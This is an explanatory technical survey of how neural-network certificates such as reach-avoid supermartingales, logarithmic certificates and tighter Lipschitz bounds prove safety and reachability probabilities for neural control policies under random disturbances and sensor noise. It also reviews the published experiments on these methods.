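A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. In most experiments in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops et al., 2024), the policy and the certificate each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons.

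The loop needs a reasonable starting policy, because training two networks together from scratch tends to be unstable. Žikelić and colleagues train one with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a reward of 1 in the target set and −1 in the unsafe set.

The learner then works with a finite collection of states. For each condition in the definition of a RASM, a loss term measures how badly the candidate V violates it:

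- at initial states, the largest value of max(V(x) − 1, 0)
- at unsafe states, the largest value of max(1/(1 − ρ) − V(x), 0)
- at states outside the target, the average of max(Ê[V(x′)] − V(x) + τK, 0)

Ê[V(x′)] is the average of V over 16 randomly drawn next states, and τK is a safety margin explained below. The loss needs no term for non-negativity, because the last layer applies log(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. The learner changes the networks' weights in small steps that reduce the total loss.

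The loss covers only the sampled states and disturbances, so a loss of zero does not prove that the certificate is valid. A valid certificate can also have a positive loss if the 16 draws are unrepresentative. Žikelić and colleagues prove that this error vanishes as the number of draws grows.

The verifier covers the state space with small cells and tries to prove the conditions on each one. When a cell fails, the method of Badings and colleagues checks whether V violates the condition itself at the cell's centre. If it does, a finer grid cannot help, so the learner receives the centre as a counterexample. If V fails only the stricter condition with the margin, the verifier splits the cell and checks the pieces. The learner then retrains on batches in which a quarter of the states are counterexamples, and the loop repeats until every cell passes or time runs out.

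A large margin τ in the loss forces the learner to find a V that falls steeply, which is harder to train but needs only a coarse grid to verify. A smaller τ makes training easier, but verification then needs a finer grid and more computation. Badings and colleagues start at τ = 0.001 for most two-dimensional systems and multiply it by 0.8 in each round.

If every cell passes, the proof is valid regardless of how the learner found V. If the search runs out of time, the policy may be unsafe, or a certificate may exist that the search missed.

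### Keeping the policy or changing it

The learner can hold the policy fixed and train only the certificate. Designers usually want to do this when they try to certify an existing controller, but the training may not produce a proof.

Alternatively, the learner can train both networks jointly. The third loss term contains V(f(x, π(x), ω)), so training can reduce it either by reshaping V or by changing π to choose an action that leads to a state with a lower V. Starting from three briefly trained policies, Žikelić and colleagues could certify none with the policy fixed and two with joint training. The pendulum policy failed either way, which suggests that joint training can repair a policy only if it starts out reasonably good.

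A certificate from joint training applies only to the final policy. The loss contains no reward term, so a policy originally trained for speed or low energy use may lose some of that performance during joint training, and the designer needs to measure its reward again.

### From one state to a whole cell

Every state in a cell with mesh size τ differs from the cell's centre by at most τ, summed over the coordinates. Badings and colleagues use d-dimensional boxes with sides of length 2τ/d as cells.

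Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. Let x be any state in the cell with centre c, and suppose the same disturbance is applied to x and c.

1. The two states differ by at most τ, so the two actions differ by at most L_π·τ.

2. The dynamics take the state and the action as inputs. Together these differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ, so the next states differ by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)τ.

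3. The values of V at the next states therefore differ by at most τK, where K = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1).

This holds for every disturbance and so also for the average. Let V_min be a guaranteed lower bound on V over the cell. It is then enough to check that

E[V(x′) | c] < V_min − τK.

If a cell passes this check, every state x in it satisfies E[V(x′) | x] < V_min ≤ V(x). Because there are finitely many cells, the smallest gap over all cells serves as the fixed decrease ε that a RASM requires. The conditions on initial and unsafe states do not involve the dynamics, so the verifier can check them using only upper and lower bounds on V over each cell.

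Žikelić and colleagues used a larger margin, with K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1), because they compared the expectation with V(c) instead of V_min and had to allow for the change in V between c and x. Badings and colleagues also use separate Lipschitz constants for how strongly the next state depends on the current state and on the action, which are 1.79 and 8.4 in their pendulum. For a policy with L_π = 0.47, this lowers K from 12.3·L_V to 5.7·L_V, so the cells can be more than twice as wide.

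The proof depends on these constants being correct. For a four-dimensional drone, Badings and colleagues list 0.5 as the constant for the action, but the dynamics in their paper give 0.625, because a unit change in the action changes the position by 0.125 and the speed by 0.5. If their software also used 0.5, its margin for the drone was too small.

### Bounding the expected next value

The check at the centre of a cell still contains an expectation over all disturbances, and for a neural network this generally has no formula. An average over random draws would not do, because it could be too low by chance. The verifier instead splits the set of disturbances into cells C and uses

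E[V(x′) | c] ≤ the sum over all C of P(ω ∈ C) × (an upper bound on V(x′) for ω in C).

Suppose that V(x′) = 1 + ω at some centre, and that ω has the triangular distribution on [−1, 1], whose density peaks at 0 and falls linearly to 0 at both ends. The true average of V(x′) is 1. With two noise cells, each has probability ½ and the largest values of V(x′) in them are 1 and 2, so the bound is 1.5. Four equally wide cells give 1.25 and twelve give 1.083. The excess over the true average reduces the margin, as τK does. Žikelić and colleagues use twelve intervals for each of two noise variables, which makes 144 noise cells for every state they check.

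The upper bound on each noise cell comes from interval bound propagation, which passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b + 1 and then applies ReLU, with a between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 2, the sum lies between −1 and 3 and the output between 0 and 3. Each layer passes its output ranges to the next, up to the last layer. The result always contains the true range but may be much wider, because the method ignores how a and b are related. If b always equals 2a, the output is exactly 1, but the method still gives a range of 0 to 3. Smaller cells reduce this error.

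Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, cannot be divided into finitely many bounded cells. Žikelić and colleagues instead express each independent noise variable as a function of a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and divide that interval. The outermost cells still correspond to arbitrarily large disturbances, so the bound there is finite only if V is bounded on the states those disturbances lead to.

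### How the work grows with dimension

A state space of width w in each of d dimensions needs (wd/(2τ))ᵈ cells. For width 1 and τ = 0.01, this is 100² = 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 200⁴ = 1.6 billion in four. With 144 noise cells for each state cell, the verifier must bound the network about 1.4 million times in two dimensions and 230 billion times in four. Halving τ multiplies the number of state cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 16 in four.

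Badings and colleagues therefore start the four-dimensional drone with τ = 0.06, which takes about 1.3 million cells. The margin τK is then six times as large as at τ = 0.01, so more cells fail and have to be split. Splitting only the failed cells saves much work if V falls steeply in most places and slowly in a few. The number of cells still grows just as fast with dimension, because halving the sides of a four-dimensional cell gives the verifier 16 new ones to check.

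### Why high probabilities are hard to certify

A RASM is at most 1 on initial states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) on unsafe ones. If the smallest distance between the two sets is dist, its Lipschitz constant must be at least

(1/(1 − ρ) − 1)/dist.

This grows in inverse proportion to the failure probability that the designer is willing to accept. At ρ = 0.999999 it is 999,999/dist.

In one of the two-dimensional test systems, the sets are 1.15 apart, so L_V is at least 870,000. With L_f = 1 and a policy constant of 2.56, K is at least 3.1 million. At an initial state, V is at most 1 and its expected next value is at least 0, so the check can pass only if τK is below 1. The grid cells must then be narrower than 0.0000004. Covering the initial set, which has an area of only 0.02, would take about 190 billion cells.

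This happens because L_V is a single constant for the whole state space. The verifier subtracts the same margin everywhere, even if V is nearly flat around the initial states and steep only near the unsafe ones. A margin that is small where V is about a million can be very large where V is about 1.

### Logarithmic certificates

Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of a RASM. A logarithmic RASM is a continuous function V that satisfies three conditions:

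- V(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state
- V(x) ≥ log(1/(1 − ρ)) at every unsafe state
- for some ε > 0, log E[exp(V(x′)) | x] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) < log(1/(1 − ρ))

If V meets these conditions, exp(V) is an ordinary RASM, so the earlier theorem applies. V itself may be negative. The minimum Lipschitz constant is now log(1/(1 − ρ))/dist, which grows far more slowly:

| Threshold ρ | Smallest possible Lipschitz constant × dist, ordinary RASM | Logarithmic RASM |
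|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 9.2 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | 13.8 |

The network also has a smaller range of values to learn. At ρ = 0.999999, the trained logarithmic certificates for the two-dimensional systems take values between −20 and 75, while an ordinary RASM would have to reach a million.

The margin works differently too. Within a cell, V(x′) changes by at most τK, so exp(V(x′)) changes by at most a factor of exp(τK). This factor can be taken out of the expectation, and the verifier only has to check that

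log E[exp(V(x′)) | c] < V_min − τK.

In terms of the RASM exp(V), the margin is a percentage of the local value instead of a fixed amount. Suppose ρ = 0.9999, K = 20, τ = 0.001 and V_min = 5, so that exp(V_min) is 148.4. The logarithmic check requires the expected next value of exp(V) at the centre to be below 145.5. A check that used the Lipschitz constant of exp(V) over the whole state space, which can be up to 10,000 times K, would require it to be below −51.6. This is impossible because exp(V) is always positive. To reach the same threshold of 145.5, that check would need cells 68 times narrower, or about 4,600 times as many in two dimensions.

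By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the average of exp(V) is at least the average of V. For a given V, the third condition is therefore stricter than requiring V itself to fall by ε on average, although the paper calls it easier. If V(x′) has a normal distribution, V must fall on average by at least ε plus half the variance of V(x′), so a V that varies widely from step to step must also fall quickly.

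In the running example, V(x) = s(x − 3) falls by 0.2s per step on average for any slope s > 0. The logarithmic condition holds only if 0.6e⁻ˢ + 0.4eˢ is less than 1, so s must be below log 1.5, or about 0.405. At s = 0.4, V falls by 0.08 per step on average, but only 0.001 of this counts towards the condition. V is then 2.8 at the unsafe state, which certifies a success probability of 1 − e^(−2.8) = 0.939. An ordinary linear RASM certifies only 0.7. The logarithmic form gives a higher bound because a linear V represents an exponential function, which fits this system much better than a straight line.

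The logarithmic form can also prove every property that the ordinary one can. Given an ordinary RASM that falls by ε per step, one can replace every value below ε/2 with ε/2 and then take the logarithm. The result satisfies all three conditions with a smaller ε.

### Tighter Lipschitz constants

Computing a smaller value of L_V or L_π shrinks the margin without changing the networks. Finding the smallest valid Lipschitz constant of a large network is intractable, so verifiers use upper bounds. The simplest method bounds how much each layer can amplify a change in its input and multiplies the results. It can badly overestimate the constant because it assumes the worst case occurs in every layer at once.

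Badings and colleagues illustrate their improvement with a small network that has two inputs, a and b, and computes

ReLU(4a − b) + 2·ReLU(−a + b).

A unit change in *a* changes the two hidden neurons by up to 4 and 1, or 5 in total. A unit change in a hidden neuron changes the output by up to 2, so the simple method gives a bound of 5 × 2 = 10. But only the second neuron has a factor of 2 in the output; the first has a factor of 1. If we weight the first neuron by ½ and the second by 1, a unit change in *a* counts as ½ × 4 + 1 = 3, and the bound falls to 3 × 2 = 6. An algorithm that works backwards from the output layer finds the best weights for every layer in a single pass.

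A further improvement uses the identity ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|. Half of each ReLU is linear, and for that half, multiplying the two layers' weights together first lets opposite signs cancel. If both neurons were linear, the network would compute 2a + b, which has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Averaging 2 and 6 gives a bound of 4. This bound is exact for this network, because raising a from 1 to 2 with b = 0 raises the output from 4 to 8.

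For networks with three hidden layers, the combined formula has eight terms and takes a fraction of a millisecond to evaluate. This speed matters because the networks change in every round of the loop, so the bound must be recomputed each time. LipBaB, a solver that gradually tightens its bound, usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better one. For the certificate of the two-dimensional system described above, at ρ = 0.999999, the fast method gives a Lipschitz bound of 84, while LipBaB gives 177 at first and 106 after ten minutes. The theoretical minimum for any logarithmic RASM of that system is 12, so smoother certificates or tighter bounds may still be possible.

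### Checking with a logic solver

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, Abate and colleagues use the solver Z3 to check neural barrier functions. They ask it to find a state s for which at least one of these statements holds:

- s is unsafe and V(s) < 1
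- s is not unsafe and E[V(x′) | s] > V(s)
- s is an initial state and V(s) ≥ p

A solver searches for a state where the candidate function V violates the barrier conditions. If no such state exists, V is a barrier function and the system fails with probability at most p from every initial state. If the solver finds one, the learner uses it as a counterexample. A binary search finds the smallest p that V can certify.

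This check needs no cells, Lipschitz constants or margin, and the state space may be unbounded. It can accept a V that meets the one-step condition with equality, such as the exact failure probability, whereas a check with a margin cannot accept such a V.

The solver needs an exact formula for the expected next value of the certificate V. One of the test programs models a robot that moves 2 units back or 1 unit forward with equal probability, so from position x the formula is ½V(x − 2) + ½V(x + 1). For more complicated programs, a symbolic tool derives the formula. With a neural policy and continuous noise, there may be no usable formula.

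The other obstacle is the size of the network. Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, and V follows a different linear formula for each combination of active and inactive neurons. Four neurons have at most 16 combinations, while the 384 hidden neurons in a certificate of the kind Badings and colleagues use have up to 2³⁸⁴. A solver can rule out many combinations at once, but the certificates in Abate and colleagues' benchmark tests have at most four neurons in a layer, and the benchmarks are small probabilistic programs without neural controllers.

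The learner also has a loss term that lowers V on the initial states, since a valid certificate with a high p is of little use. It trains the network with a smooth approximation of ReLU, which makes training easier, and the solver then checks the ReLU version. The two networks differ slightly, but this doesn't affect the proof, which covers only the ReLU network.

### Certificates in continuous time

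Physical systems move continuously, and a proof about a version with discrete steps need not carry over. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, work directly with stochastic differential equations of the form

dX = f(X) dt + g(X) dW.

The function f is the average speed of the state under the policy, and g is the strength of the noise. W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a period of length t is normally distributed with variance t. The expected-decrease condition now concerns the generator of the process, which gives the average rate of change of V. For one state variable and a V that does not depend on time, it is

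GV = f·V′ + ½g²·V″.

The first term is the ordinary rate of change of V along the drift. The second appears because the effects of equal up and down movements do not cancel when V is curved. A certificate designed for deterministic systems would omit the second term.

In the continuous version of the running example, the error drifts down at 0.2 per unit of time and the noise has variance 0.96. For V(x) = eˢˣ, the generator is (−0.2s + 0.48s²)V, which is negative only for s below 0.417, compared with a limit of 0.405 in discrete time. A certificate with s = 0.41 is therefore valid for the continuous system but not for the discrete one, even though both have the same drift and variance.

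For a reach-avoid guarantee, V must be non-negative, at most α on initial states and at least β on unsafe ones. GV must also be below some fixed negative number at every state outside the target where V is at most β. The system then reaches the target while avoiding unsafe states with probability at least 1 − α/β. Since GV at a state depends only on derivatives at that state, the verifier does not have to divide the noise into cells. Neustroev and colleagues use interval bound propagation for the check. V must be twice differentiable, which rules out ReLU certificates. Their formula for several state variables has no mixed second derivatives, so it applies when each source of noise acts on only one variable.

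Their theorem also gives a lower bound on the probability that the system stays in the target afterwards, provided V falls on average whenever it is above a low level inside the target. This condition is not enough, because V may rise on average below that level. V can then repeatedly climb back above it, and over an infinite time even an unlikely escape from the target will eventually happen. For example, a population with noisy logistic growth tends to shrink when it is large, yet it can have probability 1 of eventually exceeding any given size. The bound holds if V also never rises on average below the low level, because Ville's inequality then covers all later times at once.

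### Building the conditions into training

*Training with Hard Constraints*, published in February 2026, also deals with continuous time, but it enforces the certificate conditions during training. The usual loss measures violations only at sampled states, so it can be zero even if the conditions fail between them. One way to cover those states is to compute a guaranteed upper bound on the violation over each cell of a grid and use the sum of these bounds as the loss. If this loss reaches zero, training has produced the proof, with no need for counterexamples or a separate search.

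Such training also favours networks that are easy to verify. Interval bounds may be tight for one certificate and loose for another that satisfies the conditions equally well, and a loss based on sampled states does not measure this difference. However, every round of training must process ranges for the whole grid, and the number of cells still grows with dimension.

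## Experiments with random disturbances: reaching targets, staying safe and stabilising

Researchers have so far certified neural controllers under process noise mainly on small simulated systems. Two appear in most experiments. One is a linear system with two state variables and a single action that affects both. The other is an inverted pendulum, described by its angle and speed, which a motor has to balance upright. Bounded triangular noise disturbs both systems at every step. Because the systems are simulated from known equations, the model in each proof matches them exactly.

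### Stabilising a system

A controller stabilises a system if, with probability 1, the state enters a given region and eventually stays there. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* proved stabilisation for both systems, assuming that the state cannot leave the region once it has entered. Under this assumption, the certificate only has to prove that the state reaches the region, and a ranking supermartingale is enough for that.

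Each policy was trained with proximal policy optimisation and had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The certificate network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The certificates prove that the system reaches the region |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.2 from every starting state with |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.5. Training and checking took 559 seconds for the linear system and 176 seconds for the pendulum.

The same paper tested how much the verifier overestimates the certificate's expected next value. For 100 random pendulum states, it compared the guaranteed bound with the certificate's average value over 1,000 sampled next states. The two were close with a modest number of noise cells and converged as the number grew, so this overestimate need not loosen the result much in two dimensions.

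The paper's exponential bound on the arrival time contains an error. It uses a limit c on how far the state can move in one step, but Azuma's inequality requires a limit on how much V can change, which is c times the Lipschitz constant of V. In the running example, V(x) = 1,000x is a ranking supermartingale with ε = 200 and c = 1. The formula gives a probability below 10⁻¹⁴ for a run of 100 steps or more, while the true value is about 0.0007. The proofs of arrival do not use this bound.

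A pendulum in a gusty room can always be knocked out of a small region, so the assumption that it never leaves is often false. Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, removed it by adding a condition inside the region. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of V and Δ the longest possible step. For some positive numbers M, ε and δ, their certificate V is non-negative and satisfies two conditions:

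- V falls by at least ε per step on average wherever V ≥ M
- V ≥ M + LΔ + δ everywhere outside the region

By the ranking argument, every run reaches a state where V ≤ M. One step from there can raise V to at most M + LΔ, so the state is still inside the region. By Ville's inequality, V then climbs on to M + LΔ + δ before returning to M with probability at most

p = (M + LΔ)/(M + LΔ + δ).

The state therefore leaves the region N times with probability at most pᴺ. This bound tends to 0 as N grows, so with probability 1 the state leaves only finitely often.

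Ansaripour and colleagues certified modified versions of both systems in 3,660 and 2,619 seconds, training the policy together with the certificate. The regions covered 97% of the linear system's state space and 98% of the pendulum's, including states in which the pendulum hangs almost straight down. However, the certificates confine the runs to a smaller learned subset, which the paper plots.

### The first reach-avoid certificates

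Žikelić and colleagues gave both systems unsafe sets and added a collision avoidance task, in which a point has to cross a square without hitting two obstacles. The policies again had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and each search had a three-hour limit. They also tried a simpler method, which trains a ranking supermartingale without regard to safety and then measures how large its values are on the unsafe states.

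| System | Certified with a RASM | Certified with the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | none |

The simpler method does worse because nothing in its training pushes V up on the unsafe states.

The policies in these results had 100 rounds of reinforcement learning before the search began. The briefly trained policies from the previous section had only 20, and with them joint training certified probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance. The longer-trained policy for the linear system reached 93.3%, so a certified probability depends on how the search went as well as on the quality of the controller.

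### How hard the tasks are

All three tasks have a perfect solution. In the linear system, the next state is

x₁′ = x₁ + 0.045x₂ + 0.45u + 0.01ω₁

x₂′ = 0.9x₂ + 0.5u + 0.005ω₂,

with both noise terms between −1 and 1. A run starts with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.25 in size and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is the square where both are at most 0.2 in size. The policy u = −0.8x₁ sends every initial state into the target in a single step. From positive x₁, the new x₁ lies between 0.113 and 0.175 and the new x₂ between −0.195 and 0.015, whatever the noise does. Negative x₁ gives the mirror image.

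In collision avoidance, a controller that steers each coordinate towards 0 as fast as possible reaches the target within six steps and never comes near an obstacle. In the pendulum task, a controller can aim for a speed of 0.6 towards the upright position while the angle exceeds 0.18, and for a speed of 0 after that. It reaches the target within eight steps under any noise.

The best possible success probability is therefore 1 in each task, so the certified 90–93% reflects the limits of the certificates or of the trained policies. For the hand-written policies above, one could prove success by considering only the worst-case noise, without probability theory. These tasks test whether the training and the verifier work, but they provide little evidence about systems in which some failures are unavoidable, where a probabilistic bound is most useful.

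### Thresholds up to 99.9999%

Badings and colleagues reused the three tasks and added a harder layout of the linear system, with unsafe states between the start and the target. Their policies had three hidden layers of 128 neurons and were pretrained for 100,000 steps, which took less than 30 seconds. They then trained the policies further, jointly with the certificate. For each task and threshold, they made ten runs with different random seeds, each limited to 30 minutes on one graphics card, and counted the combination as a failure if three or more runs timed out.

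They compared four verifiers: one with both of their improvements (logarithmic certificates and tighter Lipschitz constants), one with each improvement alone, and one with neither. The last is their own version of the verifier of Žikelić and colleagues. The highest threshold that each verifier could certify was as follows:

| Task (number of state variables) | Both | Logarithm only | Lipschitz only | Neither |
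|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system (2) | 0.999999 | 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |
| Linear system, harder layout (2) | 0.999999 | 0.99 | none | none |
| Pendulum (2) | 0.999999 | 0.999999 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Collision avoidance (2) | 0.999999 | 0.999999 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Triple integrator (3) | 0.999999 | 0.999999 | 0.9 | none |
| Planar robot (3) | 0.9999 | none | none | none |

The logarithm matters most for high thresholds, as the theory predicts. The tighter Lipschitz constants mainly save time on the easier tasks, but the harder layout and the planar robot need both improvements.

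With both, a higher threshold adds little time. The pendulum took 77 seconds at 0.8 and 137 at 0.999999, and the original linear system took 47 and 42. The older verifier took 88 seconds for the linear system at 0.8 and 699 at 0.999, and failed at 0.9999. Perfect policies exist for at least four of the six tasks, so these figures do not show that certification gets harder as a controller's true success probability approaches the threshold. In the triple integrator, for example, an action of −0.205 sends every initial state with positive x₁ into the target in one step, and +0.205 does the same for the others.

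### What a time-out means

The older verifier failed on the pendulum and collision avoidance at 0.9, but Žikelić and colleagues had already used the method to certify 92.1% and 90.4% on the same tasks. They allowed three hours instead of 30 minutes, and their networks and training details also differed. Badings and colleagues wrote their own version of the method to compare all four verifiers on the same hardware, and its results are generally in line with the original ones. Still, the comparison shows only how much more the new verifier can certify with a fixed amount of computing, so it does not establish the limits of the old method.

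The results also depend on the training settings, and no setting worked for every task. Badings and colleagues repeated the two-dimensional tests at 0.999999 with policies from four other reinforcement learning algorithms, trained for 10,000, 100,000 or a million steps. With one pair of values for the decrease condition's weight in the loss and its safety margin, 5 of the 12 combinations of algorithm and training length failed on the pendulum. All 12 succeeded with another pair, but they took longer, and some policies trained for a million steps failed on other tasks.

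A designer would need evidence of actual failures, from simulation or a certified lower bound, to conclude that five ways of training a pendulum controller were unsafe. A designer who knew only the results for the first pair of values might have drawn that conclusion without such evidence.

In the same tests, verification tended to take slightly longer for policies that had received more reinforcement learning, which Badings and colleagues suggest may be a sign of over-training for reward. Unlike the policies in the main experiment, these were trained without a penalty for large Lipschitz constants, which make verification harder.

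### Continuous time

A discrete-time certificate does not cover what happens between steps. In the harder layout of the linear system, the unsafe strip is 0.2 wide, while a full action moves x₁ by 0.45. For example, a full action takes the state from (1, 0) to about (0.55, −0.5) in one step, and the straight line between these points crosses the strip. The proof correctly treats this step as safe, but a physical system that moved along that line would enter the unsafe set.

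Neustroev and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying the continuous motion directly. They tested two systems with two state variables each, using five random seeds. The first is a pendulum with a neural policy and noise acting on its speed. Each verification attempt took 15 seconds on average, and a run needed about three attempts. For the second system, each attempt took 21 seconds and a run needed about eleven. The experiments certified existing controllers without changing them.

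The second system is a pair of variables whose noise is proportional to their size, with the policy π(x) = −x. The printed equation subtracts this action, which would drive the state away from 0, so the sign is presumably a misprint. With the sign corrected, the certificate can be a simple formula instead of a neural network, because rᵖ, where r is the distance from 0, falls on average for every power p from 2 to 75. If the unsafe states are at least 20% farther from 0 than the initial ones, using r⁷⁵ bounds the probability of failure by 1.2⁻⁷⁵, about one in a million. The pendulum is the stronger test, because its motion involves a sine and its policy is a neural network.

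### More state variables

Badings and colleagues give the clearest evidence on how the method scales, because they used it in two, three and four dimensions. Although they had to start with a coarser grid as the dimension rose, the number of cells still grew from 90,000 for the two-dimensional linear system to about 420,000 in three dimensions and 1.3 million in four.

| State variables | Highest certified threshold | Time and reliability |
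|---|---|---|
| 2 (four tasks) | 0.999999 | 42 to 175 seconds on average; at most one time-out in ten runs |
| 3 (triple integrator) | 0.999999 | 454 seconds on average; no time-outs |
| 3 (planar robot) | 0.9999 | 400 seconds on average; one time-out in ten runs |
| 4 (drone) | 0.9999 | up to 90 minutes; five of ten runs succeeded |

The drone's policy and certificate also had one fewer hidden layer than the other networks. The drone's five successes are less certain than the other results because its Lipschitz constant may be wrong, as noted earlier.

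The number of state variables limits verification much more than the size of the policy does. Ansaripour and colleagues point out that their verifier's work grows only linearly with the size of the policy network. Reinforcement learning policies for simple control tasks typically have two hidden layers of 128 neurons. A rigid drone that moves and turns in three dimensions has twelve state variables, counting positions, angles and their rates of change, so a grid with only ten cells per variable would have a trillion cells.

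In February 2026, *Training with Hard Constraints* reported certificates for continuous-time systems with up to five state variables, which is roughly the method's practical limit. To use fewer cells, the method splits only those with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells again during training.

For larger systems, the same paper samples many states and looks for a certificate that meets the conditions at all of them, instead of covering the whole state space. Every layer except the last is held fixed, so the certificate depends linearly on the remaining weights, and linear programming can find suitable values even for a very large sample. This scales to at least ten state variables. It gives a statistical guarantee that, with high confidence, the conditions hold on all but a small share of the state space.

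That share can be wide even when its volume is small. Suppose a fixed certificate passes the test at a million states drawn uniformly from a ten-dimensional cube. With 95% confidence, violations then fill at most three millionths of the volume. But a smaller cube with that volume is 28% as wide as the whole one. If a run enters it, V may rise there at every step, and the bound on the probability of failure no longer follows. *Training with Hard Constraints* states that it guarantees nothing inside the uncovered region. Its results in up to five dimensions are proofs, but its ten-dimensional results are only evidence that a certificate is nearly right.

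### Certified and simulated probabilities

A certified probability is a lower bound, so we need a second number to judge how tight it is. Simulation provides one for some systems. For the three early tasks, the calculation above gives the best value any policy could reach. The table also includes Xue's two polynomial tests from the section on tightness, although these had no neural controller.

| System | Certified success probability | Value for comparison |
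|---|---|---|
| Linear system, Žikelić and colleagues | 0.933 | 1 (best possible) |
| Pendulum, Žikelić and colleagues | 0.921 | 1 (best possible) |
| Collision avoidance, Žikelić and colleagues | 0.904 | 1 (best possible) |
| The same three tasks, Badings and colleagues | 0.999999 | 1 (best possible) |
| Four continuous-time systems, *Training with Hard Constraints* | 0.95 | every simulated run succeeded |
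| Xue's first polynomial test | 0.83 | 0.8445 (simulated) |
| Xue's second polynomial test | 0.55 | 0.5815 (simulated) |

Badings and colleagues later closed the gaps in the first three rows almost completely, so those gaps came from the method rather than the tasks. The gap in the continuous-time row is partly due to the choice of 0.95 as the threshold to aim for in training. A higher threshold might also have succeeded.

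Only Xue's tests show how tight a certificate can be when the true probability is well below 1; none of the neural results in the table do. The certified values in Xue's tests came close to the simulated ones, but the certificates were high-degree polynomials in only two state variables. A useful benchmark would have enough noise that even the best controller fails in, say, 5% of runs, and would report the final policy's simulated failure rate next to the certified bound.

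Neural certificates can be much tighter than linear ones even when the network is tiny, as the running example shows. The best linear barrier function, x/10, gives a bound of 0.3 on a failure probability of 0.042. Adding a single ReLU neuron gives

B(x) = [x + 1.25·max(x − 3.6, 0)]/18.

This function is 0 at the target and 1 at the unsafe state. Each unit step raises it by at most 1.5 times as much as the step below, the largest ratio that odds of 0.6 to 0.4 allow, so it does not rise on average. At the starting error of 3 it gives a bound of 0.167. A second neuron, which adds 2.8125·max(x − 5.6, 0) inside the brackets and changes the divisor to 30.375, lowers the bound to 0.099. Each neuron adds one bend, and a few bends follow the exponential shape of the exact solution far better than a straight line does. The same effect can help the very small networks that Abate and colleagues check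 with a logic solver.

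## Experiments with noisy sensors: bounds on a policy's reward and safety

A noisy sensor makes the controller act on a wrong reading, but it doesn't change the system's dynamics. Two studies by Zhi and colleagues have tested certificates in this setting. One, published in March 2024, bounds a policy's total reward under sensor noise, and they describe it as the first to do so. The other introduced UniQQ, a tool that bounds the probability of failure.

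Both studies use the sensor model from the first section, in which the error δ has a known distribution and is the only source of randomness. An average over δ replaces the average over process noise, so the learner–verifier loop needs few changes. The proofs assume that a new error is drawn at every step, so they do not cover a sensor that always reads two degrees too high unless the designer makes that offset part of the state.

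### Certificates for total reward

Zhi and colleagues take the cost certificates from the section on expected reward, replace costs with rewards, and call the results upper reward supermartingales and lower reward submartingales. On terminal states, where runs end, the certificates' values lie between K and K′. The expected total reward from a state s is then at most h(s) − K for an upper certificate h and at least h(s) − K′ for a lower one.

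The experiments used four tasks. In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. B1 and B2 are small nonlinear systems from reachability research.

| Task | State variables | Policy network | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 3 layers of 200 neurons | discrete |
| MountainCar | 2 | 2 layers of 200 neurons | discrete |
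| B1 | 2 | 2 layers of 100 neurons | continuous |
| B2 | 2 | 2 layers of 300 neurons | continuous |

Each task has two policies, one trained on exact states and the other on abstract states. An abstract state is a block of the state space in which the policy always takes the same action, so the verifier can easily compute the expected next value of h exactly. It multiplies the probability that the sensor reading falls in each block by the value of h after that block's action, and adds up the results. For policies trained on exact states, the verifier has to use interval bounds over cells of noise.

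The sensor errors were uniform or Gaussian. For each initial state, the study compared the certified bounds with the average reward over 200 simulated episodes. In the plots, the bounds enclose the simulated averages for all four tasks. The study describes the bounds as tight but gives no figures for the gaps. It found no general link between the amount of noise and the tightness of the bounds. In MountainCar, for instance, more noise lowered the reward but left the gap between the bounds about the same.

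On a 32-core processor, a search took 22 to 38 minutes for CartPole and 9 to 20 minutes for B1. Lower certificates always took longer to find than upper ones. Searches were 3% to 35% shorter for policies trained on abstract states, but both the policies and the way of computing the average differed in this comparison.

Starting with a coarse grid could make the search slower overall. For MountainCar, a search that started with a mesh size of 0.014 took three rounds and 3,484 seconds, while one that started at 0.01 finished in one round of 1,240 seconds. For CartPole, the search timed out after an hour with a mesh size of 0.04 but succeeded with 0.02. The same comparison lists 1,427 seconds for B1, but the main results list 623 seconds for that setting. The larger figure is probably a copying error, because it and its split into training and checking time are identical to an entry for CartPole.

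The noise in these tests is large, and it has the same size for every state variable, whatever the variable's scale. A standard CartPole run ends when the pole tilts by about 0.21 radians, and one test uses errors of up to 0.2. In standard MountainCar the speed never exceeds 0.07, and one test adds errors of up to 0.1. The theorem on expected reward assumes that the expected running time is finite. Heavy noise helps to satisfy this assumption in CartPole, where a policy that balances the pole forever would violate it.

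### What the check does to the bounds

The verifier does not use the actual reward at each state. For an upper certificate, it requires

E[h(s′) | s] ≤ h(s) − r_max − m at every non-terminal grid state,

where r_max is the largest reward available anywhere and m is the margin for the states between grid points. For a lower certificate it uses the smallest reward, r_min.

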